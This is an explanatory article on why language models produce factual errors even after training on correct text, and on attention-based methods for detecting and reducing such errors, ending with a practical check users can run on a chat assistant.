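Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models make mistakes even when they learn from error-free text. Kalai and Vempala had argued in 2024 that calibrated models must make things up at a rate that depends on the training data. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right.

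A model can get a birthday wrong even if every birthday in its training text is correct. Suppose the text gives thousands of birthdays but leaves out one person's. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the missing one from the others. But the training text nearly always continues with a date after "Her birthday is". The best prediction therefore gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, and a date picked this way is wrong about 364 times out of 365.

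The main objection is that a model could answer "I don't know" whenever no date has a high probability. The argument applies to a model that continues text as its training data would, and developers can train that model further to withhold uncertain answers. Such errors are therefore avoidable in principle, but the model has to detect its own uncertainty, and it becomes less useful if it declines to answer too often.

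Models can also make mistakes on material that follows a pattern. As a control, Krestnikov trained models on multiplication problems with only correct solutions, then compared the probabilities they assigned to 18 candidate answers. The model with 86 million parameters assigned 99.7% of the total to the right answer. The model with 3.5 million parameters assigned it only 64.1%, and the rest went to wrong answers that had never appeared in its training text.

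A false answer doesn't prove that the training data contained the same falsehood. The Qwen models gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers after training on the corrected bushfire posts, compared with 17 of 36 after training on the false posts. One model gave the number of people charged by police as 14, although the corrected posts had given the correct figure of 24.

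## Can these errors be detected or reduced through attention?

Readers can't tell from an answer's text alone whether the model copied it from a faulty document or recalled it correctly from memory. Software that runs the model can read its attention weights, and researchers have used them to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The weights contain information about errors, but most detectors can't pick it up on models or tasks they weren't trained on. Changing attention while the model writes can reduce some errors, mostly by making the model follow the prompt more closely, which helps only if the information in the prompt is correct.

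### Attention to the words that limit the answer

The question "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in" contains a name that the answer has to fit. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, call such a name a constraint. They recorded how much weight each head put on it from the last position before the answer, taking the highest weight if the name had several tokens. A simple classifier then estimated the probability that the answer was right:

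$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_h \beta_h \max_{i \in C} w^h_{Ti}\Big)$$

Here $w^h_{Ti}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from the last position $T$ to token $i$ of the constraint $C$. Training sets the coefficients $\beta_h$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. The table compares the attention classifier with the probability that Llama-2 70B gave its own answer:

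| Question | Answers right | AUC, probability | AUC, attention | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 66% | 91 | 81 | 91 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 85 | 79 | 85 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 83 | 77 | 85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 75 | 73 | 80 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 66% | 74 | 74 | 77 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 58 | 78 | 70 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 82 | 98 | 97 |

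Probability was the better signal for four kinds of question and attention for two. The mother-tongue result may overstate how well the classifier detects errors. The 7-billion-parameter model got 48% of those questions right, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model scored 66% on birth years and the smaller one only 18%. An answer counted as right only if it matched the expected words exactly, so the classifier may partly have detected prompts that led to a different phrasing.

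Low attention to a name often means that the person is obscure. Attention weights alone predicted how well known a basketball player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. But popularity doesn't fully explain why attention predicts errors. In the 7-billion-parameter model, attention predicted errors about birth years with an AUC of 81, compared with 74 for a direct measure of the player's popularity.

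Attention can also indicate which part of a question the answer fails to fit. When the 70-billion-parameter model was asked to name a book by a certain author from a certain period, the AUC was 85 for errors about the author and 82 for errors about the date. The answer's probability is a single number, so it can't distinguish the two. But someone must first mark the constraints in the question, which is harder in an ordinary conversation than in questions built from a template.

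### Attention to the source

A model that summarises a document can add details that the document doesn't contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect this by comparing each head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text the model has written so far:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar w_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar w_{\text{prompt}} + \bar w_{\text{own}}}$$

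The bars stand for the average weight per token. Suppose a head gives a total weight of 0.9 to a prompt of 900 tokens and 0.1 to the 10 tokens the model has written. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, so the ratio is only 0.09, even though nine tenths of the head's attention is on the prompt. If the head splits its attention the same way after 100 written tokens, the ratio is 0.5. One ratio therefore means little by itself, and a classifier has to learn from the ratios of all heads together. For some heads, a low ratio was associated with correct text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the model's writing consistent with itself.

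The classifier was trained on answers and summaries by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. When it was trained on one task, tested on the other and given the boundaries of each passage, its AUC was 82 to 85. A classifier that used the residual stream did about as well. In practice the boundaries aren't given, and with fixed windows of eight tokens instead, the AUC fell to 66, still above the 56 to 59 of the residual-stream classifiers.

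The ratio counts everything in the prompt as source, including instructions. *AggTruth* (2025) names this as a possible weakness when the input changes. The ratio also counts attention to a sink at the first token as looking back, even though this attention retrieves almost no information.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure the use of the source and the use of memory separately. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Their first score takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their final vectors are to the vector at the current position. The second applies the logit lens before and after an MLP layer and measures how much the layer changes the prediction. The risk of an unsupported statement is

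$$H = \alpha \sum_{\ell} P_\ell - \beta \sum_{h} E_h$$

where $P_\ell$ is the memory score of MLP layer $\ell$, $E_h$ is the source score of head $h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. The sums include only late MLP layers and copying heads whose scores correlated with errors.

In Llama-2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher source scores in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones. Further analysis suggested that heads usually attended to the right text and the model lost the information afterwards. A detector that used only attention weights would miss such cases.

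### New tasks and new models

On RAGTruth, a set of model responses that people have checked against their sources, ReDeEP's two versions had AUCs of 73 and 75 for Llama-2 7B. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own text, got 51. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, then broke down the result by task:

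| Task | Responses with unsupported content | AUC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Turning structured data into text | 86% | 40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 58 |
| All three together | – | 73 |

The overall figure is higher than the figure for any single task because models' error rates differ so much between tasks. A detector can score well by identifying the task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every response to a structured-data prompt and no others, and it had an AUC of 71.

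ReDeEP also depended on settings tuned to each dataset. For Llama-3 8B on a second dataset, Dolly, its AUC was 62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. Simple classifiers on the residual stream often matched or beat the more elaborate methods, but they also fell close to chance on a new dataset.

Moving a detector to a new model is harder still, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. At one unsupported token, the ratio of head 13 in layer 30 was near its maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 pairs of heads with the same number, the correlation between the two models' ratios was 0.04. A classifier that learned to rely on head 13 in one model would therefore be using the wrong head in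 the other.

Chuang and colleagues got around this by fitting a mapping between the heads of two Llama-2 models that processed the same text. The detector they trained on the 7-billion-parameter model then had an AUC of 74 to 78 on the 13-billion-parameter model, when they supplied the passage boundaries and tested it on a new task. However, both models belong to the same family.

LEMON gives the same result whatever order the heads in a layer come in, so it can't rely on their numbers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each model had been the sixth. They scored the three RAGTruth tasks separately, so recognising the task didn't help:

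| Detector | Average AUC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| CHARM, an earlier network that reads attention patterns | 48.1 |
| Classifier on the residual stream | 51.4 |
| Lookback Lens | 51.5 |
| Lookback Lens after matching heads between models | 57.1 |
| Output probability | 59.8 |
| LEMON, attention only | 65.6 |
| LEMON, attention and output probability | 69.4 |

CHARM had outperformed Lookback Lens in the paper that introduced it, *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), so success on familiar models did not predict performance on this test. The older detectors did worse than output probability, which requires no access to attention. LEMON did better than output probability without using probabilities itself, which is good evidence that different models share some attention patterns associated with errors.

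LEMON also worked on questions that models answered from memory, although it was trained only on responses based on a source. Its average AUC across ten models was 67.7, compared with 53.8 for output probability. Output probability did better on one of the ten, Phi-4-mini.

With an AUC of 69, the detector still ranks a wrong token below a right one in almost a third of comparisons. The tested models had at most 13 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025, so it is unclear how well LEMON would work on the leading models of 2026.

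Long outputs could also be a problem, because the number of links a detector has to read grows with the square of the text length. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes full attention maps as impractical for tasks such as writing code. LEMON added only 6% to 8% to the running time of Llama-2-13B, but the researchers measured this on a single question-answering example.

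A simpler alternative is to give the document and the answer to another language model and ask whether they agree. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found this competitive with specialised detectors on responses based on retrieved documents, though every method left much room for improvement. They also found that artificial errors make detection look easy. A trained text classifier had an F1 score of 99.6% on errors that researchers had asked a model to make, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models made by themselves. Running a second model takes more computation than running a detector like LEMON, but it works with any model, including those whose attention weights are secret.

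### Tracing an answer to the prompt or to memory

Knowing where an answer came from helps show what to check, even if nobody knows whether the answer is right. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) sorted attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B by whether they draw on the prompt or on the model's memory. One example prompt includes a statement that Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter, followed by a question about his job. The answer "firefighter" must come from the prompt, and "boxer" from memory.

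The researchers traced each answer's logit backwards through the network and assigned each head a share of it. They compared each head's average share when the model gave a false answer from the prompt with its share when the model answered correctly without a document. They called the 100 heads with the largest difference in one direction "in-context heads" and the 100 with the largest difference in the other direction "parametric heads".

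Ablation supported the division between in-context and parametric heads. In Llama, removing 20 of the relevant heads lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and on whether the model was given a document. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by attention weight alone. Without the parametric heads, the model followed false documents slightly more often.

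The division isn't strict, though. Removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, probably because some of these heads process the question itself. Some heads also switch roles, as in the earlier experiments on knowledge conflicts.

To trace individual answers to their source, Kahardipraja and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how strongly each in-context head that retrieves text promoted the answer's first token. A linear classifier using these measurements classified answers as coming from the prompt or from memory with an AUC of 94 to 98. The heads' combined attention pointed to the exact source token in 97% of cases for Llama, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma.

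These figures are much better than those for detecting errors, and the task is easier. Copying leaves a direct trace in particular heads, whereas the model can produce true and false statements through the same path. The researchers also trained the classifier on documents that contradicted the true answer, so there was always a clear difference to find. If the document agrees with the model's memory, both kinds of head may promote the same word, and the answer then has no single source.

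### Changing attention while the model writes

One way to reduce these errors without changing the network is to use a detector to choose between drafts. Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write eight candidates for the next eight tokens, kept the one that the Lookback Lens detector rated best, and repeated this until the text was complete. The share of faithful news summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, and accuracy on questions about documents rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. The score on a general conversation test stayed at 5.10 out of 10. When they applied the same detector, trained on the 7-billion-parameter model, to the 13-billion-parameter version, the share of faithful summaries rose by 3.2 points.

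The main drawback is time, since the model writes eight drafts and discards seven. The method also can't help if all eight are wrong. Choosing drafts with a text classifier that checks them against the source worked equally well (59.0% and 74.2%), so the gain doesn't depend on attention in particular, but the classifier needed about 700 times as much training data.

Sun and colleagues scaled up the output of the copying heads and scaled down that of the late MLP layers whenever ReDeEP's risk score for a token passed a threshold. They tested this on three Llama models, and GPT-4o judged the resulting answers to be more truthful overall than those of the unmodified models. However, the comparison covered only accurate documents. With a false document, the same change should make the model repeat the falsehood more often.

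Kahardipraja and colleagues hid the title of a famous poem in an unrelated biography and raised the weight that retrieval heads gave to it. The models then reproduced 87% to 97% of the title, compared with 4% to 16% when the researchers changed random heads. No one had asked for a poem, so a head that is forced to attend to a passage can copy it even when it is irrelevant. *DySCO* (2026) scales attention more selectively in long texts, using heads that respond to the question to determine where attention should go.

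Another approach steers the outputs of heads towards truthful answers in general. Researchers find heads whose outputs differ between true and false statements, then shift those outputs slightly in the "true" direction at every step. The choice of heads may matter little, as the earlier experiments on Alpaca-7B suggest, and the directions may not be general. When Sun and colleagues used this method as a detector for Llama-2 7B, its AUC was 72 on RAGTruth but 55 on Dolly. Steering also adds no facts, so at best it helps the model select an answer it has already learned or decline to answer.

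Context-aware decoding avoids the question of which heads matter. The software runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{with}}(y) - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{without}}(y)$$

Suppose a document says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, when construction began, although it opened in 1889. With invented logits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are:

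| Answer | With the document | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 8 |
| 1889 | 7 | 7 | 1.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 7 = 7 |

The model alone would have answered 1889, and the correction changes this to 1887. If the document had been right and the model's memory wrong, the same calculation would have fixed the answer. The method also runs the model twice for each token. Dubanowska and colleagues describe a variant that contrasts the normal model with a copy whose retrieval heads are switched off. This variant also favours whatever those heads retrieve.

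Most of these repairs, like the earlier experiments on copy-suppression and false-premise heads, change how much the model relies on the prompt versus its memory. They do so without a way to tell which is right, so they may favor the wrong one. Removing false induction heads carries a similar risk. For a model's own earlier mistakes, written reasoning worked better and required no change to the heads.

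### A check without access to the model's internals

A user can't see attention weights in a chat window but can change the text and compare the answers. The check below takes its comparisons from the experiment by Kahardipraja and colleagues, who ran models with a document, without it and with a false one. It uses the faulty document about the Eiffel Tower and the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?"

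1. Ask with the document as it is.
2. Ask without the document.
3. Change the date in the document to 1885, wherever it occurs, and ask again.
4. Reword the question and repeat the first three steps.

Each run needs a new chat, with web search and any memory of past conversations turned off. Otherwise the model can copy its own earlier answer or find the date somewhere else.

| Document says 1887 | No document | Document says 1885 | Likely explanation |
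|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 1889 | 1885 | The model copies the document, which conflicts with its memory. Look up the date. |
| 1887 | 1887 | 1885 | The model copies the document, and its memory contains the same date. |
| 1887 | 1887 | 1887 | The answer probably comes from memory, and the document has little influence. |
| 1889 | 1889 | 1889 | Memory overrides the document. |
| 1887 | 1889 | 1889 | The model accepts one date from the document but not the other, perhaps because 1885 is less plausible. |
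| 1892 | 1889 | 1892 | The document leads to an error that it doesn't state. Look for another date in it that the model may have picked up. |

In the second row, the document and the training data agree, but this is weak evidence that the date is right, because the date in both could have come from the same faulty article.

Rewording the prompt tests how stable the answer is. If the answer changes from 1887 to 1889 while the document stays the same, the document and the model's memory have nearly equal influence, and the wording determines which one the model follows, as it did for Qwen3-14B with the capital of Poland. If the answer changes when there is no document, the model's memory of the fact is unreliable. One useful rewording is to tell the model to answer only from its own knowledge, although this instruction worked better for some assistants than for others in the earlier tests.

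Running each version only once can mislead, because chat software usually picks words partly at random. If a model answers 1889 in 80% of runs and 1887 in the rest, two runs of the same prompt will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Running each version five times makes it easier to tell the document's effect from chance.

The check traces an answer to its source, but a stable answer can still be false. It also covers only the question the user asked. A model may give the right date and still go wrong when a decision depends on it, as in the games about capitals. A user who needs the date for a decision should therefore run the same comparisons on the decision itself.
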